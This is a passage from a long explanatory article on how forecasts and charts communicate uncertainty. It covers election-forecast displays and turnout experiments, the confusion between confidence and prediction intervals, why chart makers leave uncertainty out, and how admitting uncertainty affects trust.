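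When the forecast chance of winning moved 20 points away from 50%, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1), and at 40 points away it fell by 6.9 percentage points. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect, but the shares varied by only 10 points either side of 50%, so that estimate is imprecise. The published coefficients per percentage point are fairly similar, at 0.17 for the chance of winning and 0.13 for the vote share. The difference between the two measures still matters in practice, because a move from 50% to 55% of the vote can raise the chance of winning from 50% to 87%.

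Participants seem to have considered only whether the race was open; they weren't calculating whether a vote was worth its price. Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so by the cost-loss rule a vote paid for itself only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result. A vote rarely has that high a chance in a group of any size, yet telling people they were in groups of about 32 or about 512 made no difference.

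The answer may mislead a real voter who asks this question. In a race with a million voters and a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance that a single vote decides the result is about 1 in 50,000 if the expected share is 50%. At 52%, where the favourite has an 84% chance of winning, it is about 1 in 83,000, only 40% lower. At 55%, where the favourite has a 99% chance, it is about 1 in 1.1 million, which is negligible by comparison. Gelman adds that small chances can still justify voting, because someone who cares about the whole population has more at stake in a larger electorate.

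The game is weak evidence about real turnout. Players decided within minutes and for a dollar, without the habits, sense of duty and campaigning that lead people to vote. In the Senate experiment, about 93% of people said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Urminsky, commenting on Gelman's article, reported that four of his studies with 854 people found no significant effect on intentions either. One of Westwood's team replied that an effect can't appear when nearly everyone says they will vote, which was why the team attached a cost to voting in the game.

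Urminsky also argued that any effect would rarely change a result, because people misread forecasts by a large amount only in lopsided races, where a great many voters would have to stay at home to change the outcome. His claim that misreadings are small in close races is doubtful, since his own participants took a forecast of 53% for one of 61%.

Some evidence from real elections links knowing or expecting the result to lower turnout. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls came out. But exit polls leave almost no doubt about the result, unlike forecasts. In US surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to win by quite a bit were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but they may differ from other voters in many other ways.

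Even a small effect on turnout could matter if it fell mainly on one party. Gelman imagines that 30% of voters follow these forecasts, that two-thirds of those followers are Democrats, and that followers are 5% less likely to vote. The Democratic margin would then shrink by about half a point. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. Gelman said he didn't know whether forecasts had any such effect.

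### Four displays during the 2022 midterms

Yang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Swaying the Public?*, studied forecasts during a real campaign. The team, which included Hullman, built a website with its own forecasts for 33 elections of state governors in November 2022. It recruited 1,327 people in 15 states, of whom 1,020 looked at the forecast for their own state before the election and 884 returned afterwards. Each saw one of four displays:

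- A single quantile dotplot had 100 dots, coloured by which candidate won, with a caption such as "out of 100 possible election outcomes, Kemp wins 73".
- Two quantile dotplots on the same scale showed each candidate's share, with captions giving both candidates' chances.
- Two shaded intervals showed the same shares, with captions giving the range that contained 95% of the outcomes.
- An animated board dropped balls through rows of pegs until they piled up in the shape of the forecast, with more rows for a less certain race.

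Participants answered on seven-point scales. After seeing a forecast that favoured the Democrat, they trusted its accuracy and reliability half a point more than they had trusted election forecasts in general at the start. The increase was 0.8 points when the forecast favoured the Republican. Emotions changed by similar amounts. In Nevada, the only state where the favourite lost, trust after the election was about 0.3 points lower than the researchers estimated it would have been after a correct forecast.

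The displays differed most in their effect on people's intention to vote. People who saw the two intervals rated their intention up to 0.8 points higher than people who saw the single dotplot. The intervals came with vote shares and the single dotplot with a chance of winning, but this does not seem to fully explain the gap, because the two dotplots also came with chances of winning and still produced a stronger intention to vote than the single one. Yang and colleagues suggest that two overlapping distributions make a race look closer. In written comments, 76 of the 258 people who saw the intervals mentioned that votes count for more in a close race, compared with 30 of the 264 who saw the single dotplot.

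The researchers did not ask people about voting before showing them a forecast, and all four displays showed uncertainty. The study can therefore compare the displays but can't show whether any of them made people more or less likely to vote. Also, 77% of participants said they had voted, compared with 46% of the public. In almost a third of the comments written before the election, participants said they would vote regardless of the forecast or decide on other grounds.

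The single dotplot and the intervals widened the differences between Democrats and Republicans in emotion and trust, while the two dotplots narrowed them, possibly because people found the two dotplots confusing. In about one in ten comments, people attributed an improper motive to the website, such as trying to sway the vote. The team declined to recommend a display.

### The needle

On election night in 2016, the New York Times showed its live forecast on dials like speedometers, soon known as "the needle". According to Quartz's *It's okay to look at the New York Times election needle*, the forecast began the evening at an 85% chance of a Clinton win and by 10 pm showed a 95% chance of a Trump win.

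The needles also trembled, for reasons that Gregor Aisch, one of the designers, explained in *Why we used jittery gauges in our live election forecast* (2016). The software moved each needle at random between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the simulated outcomes, so the trembling faded as the count progressed and that range narrowed. The designers wanted to show that the page was live. They also thought readers would take a still needle at the median as the one likely result, while a needle that moved between both ends of the range would make those outcomes seem possible.

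Many readers hated the needle, and one called it unethical. Aisch attributed readers' stress partly to a dislike of uncertainty and mostly to the election result. Commenters on his article complained that the needle's movement implied a trend where there was none. One, who was following it on a ferry, noticed that the needle kept moving after the phone lost its signal.

The needle worked much like a hypothetical outcome plot, but it was on a page that also updated with live results. A swing to the right could reflect a random draw or a new batch of votes from Florida, and viewers could not tell which. Aisch conceded that the team had forgotten to add an explanation. People who saw animated hurricane tracks similarly misread the movement, thinking it showed time passing. The needle also moved only within the middle half of the simulated outcomes, although the dial marked a wider range.

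The Times turned off the needle's trembling in 2017 and made it optional in 2018. FlowingData's *Needle of uncertainty* (2018) quotes the Times's warning to readers: "Switching it off only hides the uncertainty — it doesn't make it go away." By 2020 the needle moved only when the data changed, as Nieman Lab (2020) reported, and the Times ran it for just three states. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *New York Times public editor* (2020), a critic who had found the 2016 version good only for causing anxiety still said the Times should retire the needle.

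### The displays of 2024 and 2026

Forecasters have since moved towards still pictures of many outcomes. A designer at FiveThirtyEight drew the site's 2024 forecast as a pile of small squares, one for each simulated election. The Princeton Election Consortium gave Kamala Harris 265 electoral votes, with a range of 239 to 292 (270 are needed to win), and stated how far the race was from a toss-up in percentage points of the vote. The deputy graphics editor of the Times told the Reuters Institute for *Moving the needle* (2024) that the paper arranged its polling page to stress that the election could go either way.

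Readers may not want so much uncertainty in a forecast. For *Through a Live Elections Dashboard, Darkly*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 308 people live forecasts during the 2024 count. The forecasts slightly increased confidence in the count and slightly reduced belief in evidence of fraud. But in follow-up interviews with 16 of the participants, interviewees felt that the early forecasts had conveyed too much uncertainty and that they had learned nothing new from the later ones.

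For the 2026 midterms, the same designer used the squares again at FiftyPlusOne, a polling site. *How 50+1 designed our 2026 election forecast page* describes a chart with a column for every possible number of House seats, in which each square is one simulation, coloured by the winning party. A caption explains what a square means, which is sensible because 12 of the 13 people Yang's team interviewed while designing its displays mistook marks such as dots for votes, districts or polls. *Election Night 2026* (Morris, 2026) gave chances, seat ranges and a 95% range for each margin, and also described the chances in words. "Likely" covered chances from 75% to 97%, so a "likely" winner's chance of losing could be anywhere from one in four to one in 33.

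The headline number was still usually the chance of winning, and forecasters disagreed about it. A month before the election, Political Wire's *Forecasters Favor Democrats to Win House and Senate* (2026) listed these figures:

| Forecaster | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Silver | 93% | 71% |
| FiftyPlusOne | 99% | 72% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 75% | 54% |

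If all three expected the same lead in the House, Decision Desk HQ must have assumed errors about three and a half times as large as FiftyPlusOne did. Readers who saw only the chances of winning couldn't tell whether the forecasters disagreed about the lead or about the errors. The Democrats won both chambers, as PBS News reported in *Voters hand control of Congress to Democrats in sharp rebuke of Trump* (2026). The House result is only weak evidence about which forecast was better, since it was just 1.3 times as probable under the 99% forecast as under the 75% one. For this reason, Ebanks, Katz and King (2026) tell readers of *ElectIt*, another midterm forecast, to judge its calibration over many races.

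Morris's last forecast before the vote also described the uncertainty in terms of polling errors. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes his estimate that the Democrats would win 54 Senate seats if the polling errors resembled those in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, but only 50, short of a majority, if they resembled those in recent presidential years. Readers who know that polls can be wrong may find these scenarios easier to use than a percentage, but like the Bank of England's, they come without probabilities.

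### Which number to lead with

If a company would lose money under a Democratic Senate and should buy insurance when the chance of one is above 60%, it could act on Silver's 71% immediately. Urminsky and colleagues found that seeing the chance of winning also helped when they let 418 people bet up to $5 on a basketball game. Bets paid $3 for every $1 on the winning team, so backing a strong favourite was clearly worthwhile. When one team was favoured by 14 points, people who saw that margin bet $1.62 more on the favourite than on the underdog. The difference was $2.39 among people who instead saw the favourite's 91% chance of winning, which was closer to the most profitable choice. In a game with a narrow favourite, the format made no significant difference.

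The chance of winning is less useful than the vote share to someone who wants to know how the country is divided or whether a race is close. Readers who saw that Clinton had a 75% chance of winning inferred a lead of more than 20 points, when the forecast lead was about 5. There is weaker evidence that readers mistake a high chance for near certainty. They are more certain of the outcome than people who see a vote share, but when the forecast chance is 87%, their average estimate is still well below that.

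One compromise is to print both numbers. *Election Night 2026* (Dube, 2026) did this for each modelled Senate race, giving the Democrat in Texas a 69% chance of winning and a lead of 1.8 points, plus or minus 4.2. In the Senate experiment, printing both reduced the share of people who mistook the chance for a vote share from 8.6% to 2.1%. But people who saw both numbers still expected too large a victory, and their estimates of the chance were less accurate than those of people who saw the chance alone. Few members of the general public have a bet or an insurance policy to decide on, so a site for them has good reason to put the vote share and its range first and the chance of winning second.

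## Error bars that mislead: the average and the single outcome

The margin of error in the Senate experiment described an average of polls. Anyone who read it as the range of possible results would have been far too confident. Error bars are easy to misread in the same way, because they look the same whether they show the precision of an estimated average or the spread of single outcomes.

Suppose a driver can take either of two routes to the airport, and a traffic agency has timed 100 trips on each. The trips averaged 50 minutes on the northern route and 55 on the southern one, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes on both. The standard error of each average is 10 divided by the square root of 100, or 1 minute, so the 95% confidence intervals are about 48 to 52 minutes and 53 to 57 minutes, which don't overlap. The standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 minutes, and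 the 5-minute gap is about 3.5 times that. If the routes took equally long on average, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in 2,500 comparisons.

The driver can therefore be confident that the northern route is faster on average. But someone with a flight to catch makes only one trip. The difference between a random trip on one route and a random trip on the other has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1 minutes, so the chance that the northern trip is quicker is

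P(north quicker) = Φ(5/14.1), or about 64%.

Timing more trips would narrow the confidence intervals but leave the 64% unchanged. The 95% prediction intervals, about 30 to 70 minutes and 35 to 75 minutes, mostly overlap. A chart with the confidence intervals shows uncertainty and is correct, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the northern route is almost certain to be quicker tomorrow.

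### What people would pay for a better boulder

In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested whether people draw this conclusion. Participants imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther across ice and win 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres with either boulder, so the special one would win about 57% of the time instead of 50%. The extra 7 percentage points made it worth 0.07 × 250, or 17.5 Ice Dollars.

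Everyone saw a chart of the two averages, calculated from 1,000 slides with each boulder. Some people saw 95% confidence intervals, which reached about 1 metre either side of the averages, and others saw 95% prediction intervals, which reached 30 metres. Among the 1,743 people analysed, those who saw confidence intervals expected, on average, to win 86% of the time with the special boulder and offered 80 Ice Dollars for it. Those who saw prediction intervals expected to win 67% of the time and offered 50, on average.

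The offers seem reasonable given these beliefs. A boulder that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 86% is worth 90 Ice Dollars, and one that raises it to 67% is worth about 43. But the confidence intervals led people to believe something false. The size of the offers is less reliable than the difference between the groups, because the money was imaginary and the slider for making an offer started at 250.

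Some participants also read a caption that described both kinds of interval. The caption narrowed the gap in offers from 30 Ice Dollars to 18, with offers of 72 for confidence intervals and 54 for prediction intervals. It also reduced the gap in expected wins from 1.29 standard deviations of people's answers to 0.40. Even with the caption, many people relied on the picture.

The charts in the first experiment differed in more than their intervals. The vertical axis covered about 6 metres on the chart with confidence intervals, so the 4-metre advantage took up two-thirds of its height. On the chart with prediction intervals, the axis covered 60 metres and the same advantage looked tiny. In a second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, Hofman and colleagues separated the two effects by adding a chart with confidence intervals on the 60-metre axis. They also added an animation of individual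 slides. The average offers for the same boulder were:

| Display | Average offer (Ice Dollars) |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals, 6-metre axis | 88 |
| Confidence intervals, 60-metre axis | 70 |
| Prediction intervals | 52 |
| Animated slides | 49 |
| What the boulder was worth | 17.5 |

The longer axis roughly halved the difference in offers between the two kinds of interval. It had much less effect on how often people expected to win, so magnification cannot be the main reason for their false beliefs.

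Half of the participants saw a much better boulder, which slid 116 metres on average and would win 76% of the time. People who saw prediction intervals or the animation judged this chance about right, and their offers were close to the correct 65 Ice Dollars. People who saw confidence intervals again overestimated the chance of winning. Their average estimate was only 3 percentage points higher than for the weaker boulder, although the true chance was 19 points higher. Many estimates for the weaker boulder were already close to 100%, which left little room for an increase.

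At the end, participants placed 100 balls in a row of bins to show how far they thought 100 slides would go. The true standard deviation was 15.3 metres. The distributions had an average standard deviation of about 11 metres among participants who had seen confidence intervals and, for the weaker boulder, about 17.5 metres among those who had seen prediction intervals or the animation. Every group located the averages well. Participants who had seen confidence intervals understood that the intervals described the average, but they also applied them to individual slides.

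Nobody in either experiment saw the two averages without an interval, so the results can't show whether confidence intervals are worse than showing no interval. They might be, because people who see a weather forecast with no stated uncertainty usually assume some error anyway, and a confidence interval could lead them to expect a much smaller error.

Prediction intervals can confuse people too. In their 2015 comparison of animations with other displays, Hullman and colleagues showed 96 people two averages with bars that contained 95% of the individual measurements. The chance that a measurement from the second group was higher was about 75%, but most people guessed around 20% or 25%. Someone who worked out the probability correctly but for the wrong group would answer 25%. Hofman and colleagues compared these data with their own and found that such reversed answers were rarer in their study,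 perhaps because they first asked an easier question whose answer was 50%.

### Experts make the same mistake

The boulder experiments recruited members of the public, who may rarely see error bars. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Charts that showed only the precision of the estimates led even these groups to significantly overestimate the effects of treatments. Charts that also showed how much individual outcomes varied gave them a more accurate idea of the results and, on average, did not change their other impressions of the findings.

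Economists had already made a similar mistake with tables of numbers. In *Econometrics and decision making*, Soyer and Hogarth (2010) sent 257 of them an invented regression analysis (a line fitted to data) that linked a costly choice, X, to a payoff, Y. Each extra unit of X raised the payoff by 1.001 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.936 to 1.067. Individual payoffs varied around the line with a standard deviation of 29.

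For one question, economists estimated the chance that someone who chose X = 1 would get a payoff above 0.936. The correct answer is 51%, because the gap between 0.936 and the average payoff is tiny compared with the standard deviation of 29. But 60% of those who saw the usual table of results put the chance above 80%. They apparently treated the interval for the slope of the line as an interval for a person's payoff.

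The economists also had to say how large X must be to give a 95% chance of a positive payoff. The correct answer was about 47, or 82 in a second version where payoffs varied more. The table shows how many economists answered below 10.

| What the economists saw | Correct answer 47 | Correct answer 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual table of results | 72% | 67% |
| Table, scatter plot and standard deviation | 61% | 41% |
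| Scatter plot only | 3% | 7% |

Economists given only the scatter plot of individual payoffs could see how widely the payoffs varied. Many complained that they lacked the information to answer, but they were quicker and much more accurate than their colleagues. *The illusion of predictability* (2012), the published version of the study, reports that adding graphs to the table did not improve the answers, which slightly understates the benefit of the graphs when payoffs were more variable.

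Only 9% of the economists invited completed the survey, so the exact percentages may not hold for the profession. Still, the study suggests that printing both kinds of uncertainty may not solve the problem. Zhang's participants benefited when charts showed both, but the economists had a familiar table to calculate from, which may be why so many of them neglected the chart beside it.

### Reading bars and error bars

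Charts often show averages as solid bars. Newman and Scholl (2012), in *Bar Graphs Depicting Averages are Perceptually Misinterpreted*, found that people think values inside a bar are more likely than values outside it that are equally far from the average. On a bar chart of the airport routes, a 45-minute trip on the northern route would seem more likely than a 55-minute one, though both are equally likely. The driver would then underestimate the risk of a delay. The bias appeared among students, other adults and people recruited online, and it also affected decisions.

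Adding error bars did not remove the bias. Van der Bles and colleagues report that people's judgements were closer to the actual probabilities when Correll and Gleicher used two symmetrical designs, a violin plot and a gradient plot that fades as values become less likely.

In *The Uniformity Fallacy*, Wilmer and Kerns (2025) asked 134 people to copy four bar graphs from psychology textbooks and add 20 dots per bar to show where they thought the individual values were. In 27% of the drawings, nearly all the dots were inside the bar, as if its tip were the highest possible value instead of the average. Someone who made this mistake with the northern route would think that 50 minutes was always enough, when half of the trips take longer.

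In 35% of the drawings, the dots were spread evenly or bunched towards the extremes, whereas real data usually thin out there. A driver who imagined northern trips spread evenly between 30 and 70 minutes would estimate a one in eight chance of needing more than 65 minutes, almost twice the true figure. The same driver would see no chance of needing more than 70 minutes, though about one trip in 44 does.

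Just over half of the drawings contained at least one of the two errors. Statistics courses made little difference to the second error, and people who made it tended to be more confident about where they put their dots. Some of them may have spaced the dots evenly because it was the easiest way to draw 20 by hand, so the 35% could be higher than the share of people who believe that extreme values are as common as average ones.

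Researchers also struggle with error bars when the question is about averages, which confidence intervals are designed for. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medical journals to adjust a chart until two averages were only just significantly different. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers seriously misunderstood what the bars meant.

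The rule for judging from error bars whether two averages differ significantly depends on what the bars represent. Suppose the southern route had averaged 52.8 minutes instead of 55. The difference of 2.8 minutes would be about twice its standard error of 1.4, which makes it just significant. The 95% confidence intervals would be 48.0 to 52.0 and 50.8 to 54.8, which overlap by more than a minute. Bars of one standard error, another common choice, would run from 49.0 to 51.0 and from 51.8 to 53.8, with a clear gap between them. If the standard-error bars only just touched, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 16% of the time, so it would not be significant. The common rule that averages differ significantly only when their bars don't overlap, and always when they don't, therefore fails for both kinds of bar. Belia and colleagues found that researchers did not adequately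 distinguish the two.

Readers often can't tell whether an error bar shows a standard error or a standard deviation without searching the caption. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of error bars in the journal *Nature Methods* in 2012, which found that 49% showed a standard error, 42% showed a standard deviation and 5% had no explanation. With 100 measurements, a bar of one standard deviation is ten times as long as a bar of one standard error.

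Belia and colleagues also found that researchers overlooked whether the two averages came from separate groups or from repeated measurements of the same group. Suppose the agency had timed both routes on the same 100 days, and traffic that slowed one usually slowed the other, with a correlation of 0.8. The daily difference between the routes would then have a standard deviation of only 6.3 minutes. The northern route would be quicker on about 79% of days instead of 64%, with the same averages and error bars.

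Even someone who reads the overlap correctly learns only whether there is a difference. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (Helske, Helske and colleagues, 2020) reports that scientists tend to claim a significant difference when the confidence intervals for a drug and a placebo do not overlap, and often disregard how large the difference is. A driver who reasoned this way would treat a route that saves 5 minutes much like one that saves 30.

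### An experiment in which intervals helped

*Effect of Displaying Uncertainty in Line and Bar Charts* (van der Laan, de Jonge and Solcer, 2015) came to a more favourable conclusion. The researchers worked at Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office, and wanted to know whether official figures could include intervals without confusing people. They invited statistical analysts, policy makers and journalists to take an online survey. Of the 108 people who completed it, 78 worked at Statistics Netherlands and only seven were policy makers. Another 98 people started the survey but did not finish it.

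Each participant saw five kinds of line chart, each with different data, and answered two questions about what the data meant. The first was whether the values showed a rising trend, and an answer was correct if it matched a statistical test. The second was whether the value for one year was probably higher than that for the year before. The correct answer was "no" if the two intervals overlapped by more than half, and "yes" otherwise.

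| Line chart | Trend judged correctly | Yearly change judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Line only | 75% | 68% |
| Line with shaded band | 89% | 68% |
| Line with error bars | 82% | 67% |
| Shaded band only | 80% | 80% |
| Error bars only | 86% | 82% |

When people judged the trend, the shaded band raised the share of correct answers by 14 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, is roughly 3 to 25 points, so the band probably helped, but by an uncertain amount. With the same kinds of data, people who saw only the line more often found a trend that the test did not support. This is fairly direct evidence against leaving uncertainty out.

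Adding a band or error bars to the line did not improve judgements of yearly change. People did better only when the line was left out, perhaps because they read a sloping line as a change, however wide the band around it. Many Floridians also seem to have focused on the line inside the hurricane cone.

The scoring of this question was doubtful, though. If two 95% confidence intervals of equal width overlap by 60%, their errors are unrelated, and nothing else is known about the figures, there is about an 87% chance that the one with the higher estimate has the higher true value. "Probably higher" would then be a correct answer in the ordinary sense of the words, yet the researchers' rule counted it as wrong. People who saw charts without a line may have scored better partly because those charts made them more cautious, which the rule favored.

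The researchers also tested bar charts, but every version had an interval, so the results can't show whether intervals helped. When the charts left out the point estimate, people made more mistakes comparing two bars, especially with ordinary error bars. When asked to read off a value, more than half still gave a single number, usually the middle of the interval, though some gave the lower end.

Van der Laan and colleagues concluded that users of official statistics appreciate intervals and can interpret them. This is compatible with the boulder experiments. The Dutch participants answered questions about the same statistical estimates that the intervals were drawn around, whereas the boulder participants who did badly saw intervals around an average and then had to predict a single slide.

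### Matching the interval to the question

The driver might ask several questions about the two routes, and they need different displays:

| Question | Answer | What to show |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is the northern route on average? | 5 minutes, give or take 2.8 | A confidence interval for the difference |
| How long might a northern trip take? | 30 to 70 minutes | A prediction interval |
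| Will 65 minutes be enough? | Too little on 7% of northern trips and 16% of southern ones | The probability of exceeding 65 minutes |
| Will the northern route be quicker tomorrow? | 64% likely | The probability itself, or an animation of pairs of trips |

The first row matters most to a taxi company that makes thousands of trips. It needs the average saving, about 5 minutes per trip, and has little reason to care how much individual trips vary. The driver needs one of the other rows, depending on whether they want to allow enough time or choose a route. Even the prediction interval does not directly give the probabilities in the last two rows.

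Earlier research supports this. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites studies in which error bars and box plots worked best for reading an average, and cumulative curves for reading a probability. In one of these studies, people still thought error bars and box plots were more useful for making decisions. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians’ Understanding of Measurement Error* also concludes that what works depends heavily on the type of uncertainty and the judgement people have to make.

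Confidence intervals are still useful on a chart of scientific results, because readers can't judge from prediction intervals alone whether the average difference could be due to chance. Zhang's experiments suggest showing both intervals, with the individual outcomes on the same chart. But the axis must then be long enough to fit those outcomes, which can make a small but important difference between averages hard to see.

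Signal suppression also depends on whether the map shows uncertainty about the average or about a single outcome. The pixel map of Iowa clearly separated counties averaging 26 and 28 degrees when the standard errors were 0.5. But if each average came from 100 days of records, daily temperatures would have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and a random day in the warmer county would be warmer than a random day in the cooler one only about 61% of the time. Mason and colleagues complain that the literature is unclear about what "uncertainty" means, and the two meanings would produce quite different maps of these counties.

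Advice to "show the uncertainty" is therefore incomplete unless it says what the uncertainty is about. Most forecast graphics are about a single future outcome, such as the next hour's wind or next year's inflation, so they need a prediction interval or a probability. In the wind example, the confidence interval for the average peak is well below the danger mark. A grid operator who saw only that interval could easily think it perfectly safe to leave the power on, despite the 16% chance of a dangerous wind.

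## Why chart makers leave uncertainty out, and what showing it does to trust

Few chart designers showed uncertainty in 2019. Hullman examined 612 charts and maps from 121 articles published online that February. The publishers included the *Economist*, FiveThirtyEight, the Pew Foundation and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, all of which work with statistics every day. She classed 449 of the graphics as presenting data for inference, meaning that readers would use them to draw conclusions beyond the figures shown. Only 14 of the 449 (3%) showed any uncertainty, even counting charts that plotted the raw data to show how much it varied.

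The count covers one month at a few publishers, and some practices have changed since. Some election forecasts, for example, now show a square for every simulated result. But Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough*, still describe uncertainty as routinely omitted from science communication, although they studied articles on brain imaging, not charts.

### What chart makers said

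Hullman also surveyed 90 people who regularly made charts for others, and interviewed 13 designers and journalists whom she considered influential. About three-quarters of the 90 had shown uncertainty at least once in the past year, but more than a third said that it appeared in no more than 10% of their charts. Nearly half had meant to include it in a chart and then left it out. The most common reasons were these:

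| Reason for leaving uncertainty out | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Did not want to confuse or overwhelm viewers | 62% |
| Had no access to information about the uncertainty | 47% |
| Did not know how to calculate it | 26% |
| Did not want to make the data seem questionable | 17% |

The shares are out of 85 people, about twice as many as had reported leaving uncertainty out of a chart, so some were presumably describing their general habits.

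Hullman recruited her survey respondents through Twitter, and she warns that people who care about uncertainty were probably more likely to reply. Her count of published charts supports this. Only 3% of those charts showed uncertainty, but a quarter of respondents said they showed it in at least half of their charts. Even if the other respondents never showed it, the average would be at least 12.5%, about four times the published share. The survey is therefore better evidence of why chart makers leave uncertainty out than of how common each reason is.

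Interviewees also described practical obstacles. One designer's clients would not pay for the time needed to explain the uncertainty properly. Another, who had more statistical training than most, worried about quantifying the uncertainty incorrectly. Hullman points out that nobody mentioned the risk that viewers might assume even more precision if a chart left uncertainty out.

### Three beliefs that make omission seem reasonable

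Practical obstacles don't explain every case. One interviewee worked with expert statisticians, never showed uncertainty, and had not thought about why until Hullman asked. Her explanation is that leaving uncertainty out is the norm, and that three beliefs make the norm seem reasonable:

1. A chart exists to convey a message.
2. The analysis behind the chart vouches for that message.
3. Uncertainty clouds the message.

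The second belief lets designers treat uncertainty as already dealt with. One journalist said that part of the job was making sure published information was certain enough that readers did not need to see the uncertainty. Designers who hold the third belief think an error bar takes up the reader's attention, invites awkward questions about where the figures came from, and may make them look less sure than colleagues who leave it out.

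Hullman argues that these beliefs are hard to reconcile. Designers have little reason to work so hard at making a pattern stand out if viewers trust charts by default, as several interviewees thought. It is also odd for designers to avoid showing readers any sign of the analysis if they have so much faith in it.

The second and third beliefs also tend to be true of different charts. A strong analysis usually produces a narrow band, which hides little of the trend. A wide band can obscure the trend, but it also means the analysis supports the message only weakly. One respondent had left uncertainty out because it "seemed too big", which is when readers most need to see it. A journalist said of their own newspaper, "we only show it when we want to conclude the opposite". Readers therefore can't take a missing error bar as a sign that the error is small.

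Chart makers who check their data before publication still need to show uncertainty, and the check itself can exaggerate the differences they publish. Suppose one county is really 1 degree warmer than another, the standard error of the difference is also 1 degree, and a newspaper publishes only differences of at least 2 degrees. About one estimate in six will be large enough to publish. The newspaper will be right that the first county is warmer, but the differences it publishes will average about 2.5 degrees, two and a half times the true difference.

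The second belief applies even less well to forecasts. An analyst can check whether a past trend is real before a journalist publishes it, but checking cannot make a wind forecast of 44 mph certain, so a grid operator still needs to know the spread of likely speeds.

### Whether readers lose trust in the source

One of Hullman's interviewees guessed that showing uncertainty might have no effect on trust. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies that compared messages with and without uncertainty and measured trust in the source. They found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies had null results. An exploratory comparison of subgroups found no kind of study in which the effect was different.

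Two faults in the studies could have hidden a real effect, but Dries and colleagues got the same result from the seven studies that had neither. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), 18 of the 28 comparison messages contained some uncertainty themselves, in words such as "about" or "maybe". Nine studies also changed something unrelated, such as the complexity of the text.

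An average effect of zero on trust can also hide effects in opposite directions. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites work by Johnson and Slovic in which admitting uncertainty could make a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent. These two effects might cancel out when a researcher asks only about trust. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) hypothesised in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that the better the evidence fits what people already believe, the more trust a source loses by admitting doubts about that evidence.

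The effect on trust also seems to depend on the kind of uncertainty. In an experiment described in a 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, people trusted scientists and journalists more when news stories reported the scientists' own doubts about their research. Sources tended to lose credibility when experts disagreed with each other. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* found that such disputes never had a positive effect, whereas error ranges and probabilities had either a positive effect or none. Any benefit is likely to be small. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations.

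These results are reassuring for forecasters worried about their reputation, but they are mostly about text. Reporterzy.info reports that 16 of the 28 studies expressed uncertainty only in words and that few used graphics. Almost all the studies measured trust right after people read a single message.

### Trust in the number

A reader can trust a statistical office and still doubt one of its figures. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) measured trust in the figures separately from trust in their source. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Some participants also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read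 that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The table gives the average ratings for all three topics.

| What people read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

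People noticed the uncertainty in the range, but it did not significantly lower their trust in the number or the writers. The verbal statement lowered both. When van der Bles and colleagues combined four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and barely affected trust in the source, while the verbal statement lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern for ranges among 10,519 people given statistics about COVID-19.

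The verbal statement may have reduced trust more because it was vaguer. "Somewhat higher or lower" could mean 10,000 people or 300,000, whereas the range shows roughly how far off the estimate might be. But people also responded differently to formats that contained the same information. In the third experiment, unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Printing "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after this figure did not significantly reduce trust in it, but printing "±99,000" did, by about half a point. In the fourth experiment, on migration, neither format had a significant effect on trust.

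A single word such as "estimated" or "around" did not make the numbers seem any more uncertain. Readers may therefore not have noticed the stray "about" in many of the comparison messages that Dries and her co-authors reviewed, which makes it less of a worry.

The researchers also ran an experiment on the BBC News website in October 2019, asking 1,531 readers about a real article. Some read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", while others saw 3.9% alone. Those who saw the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain but trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as those who didn't.

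### Maps with blurred circles

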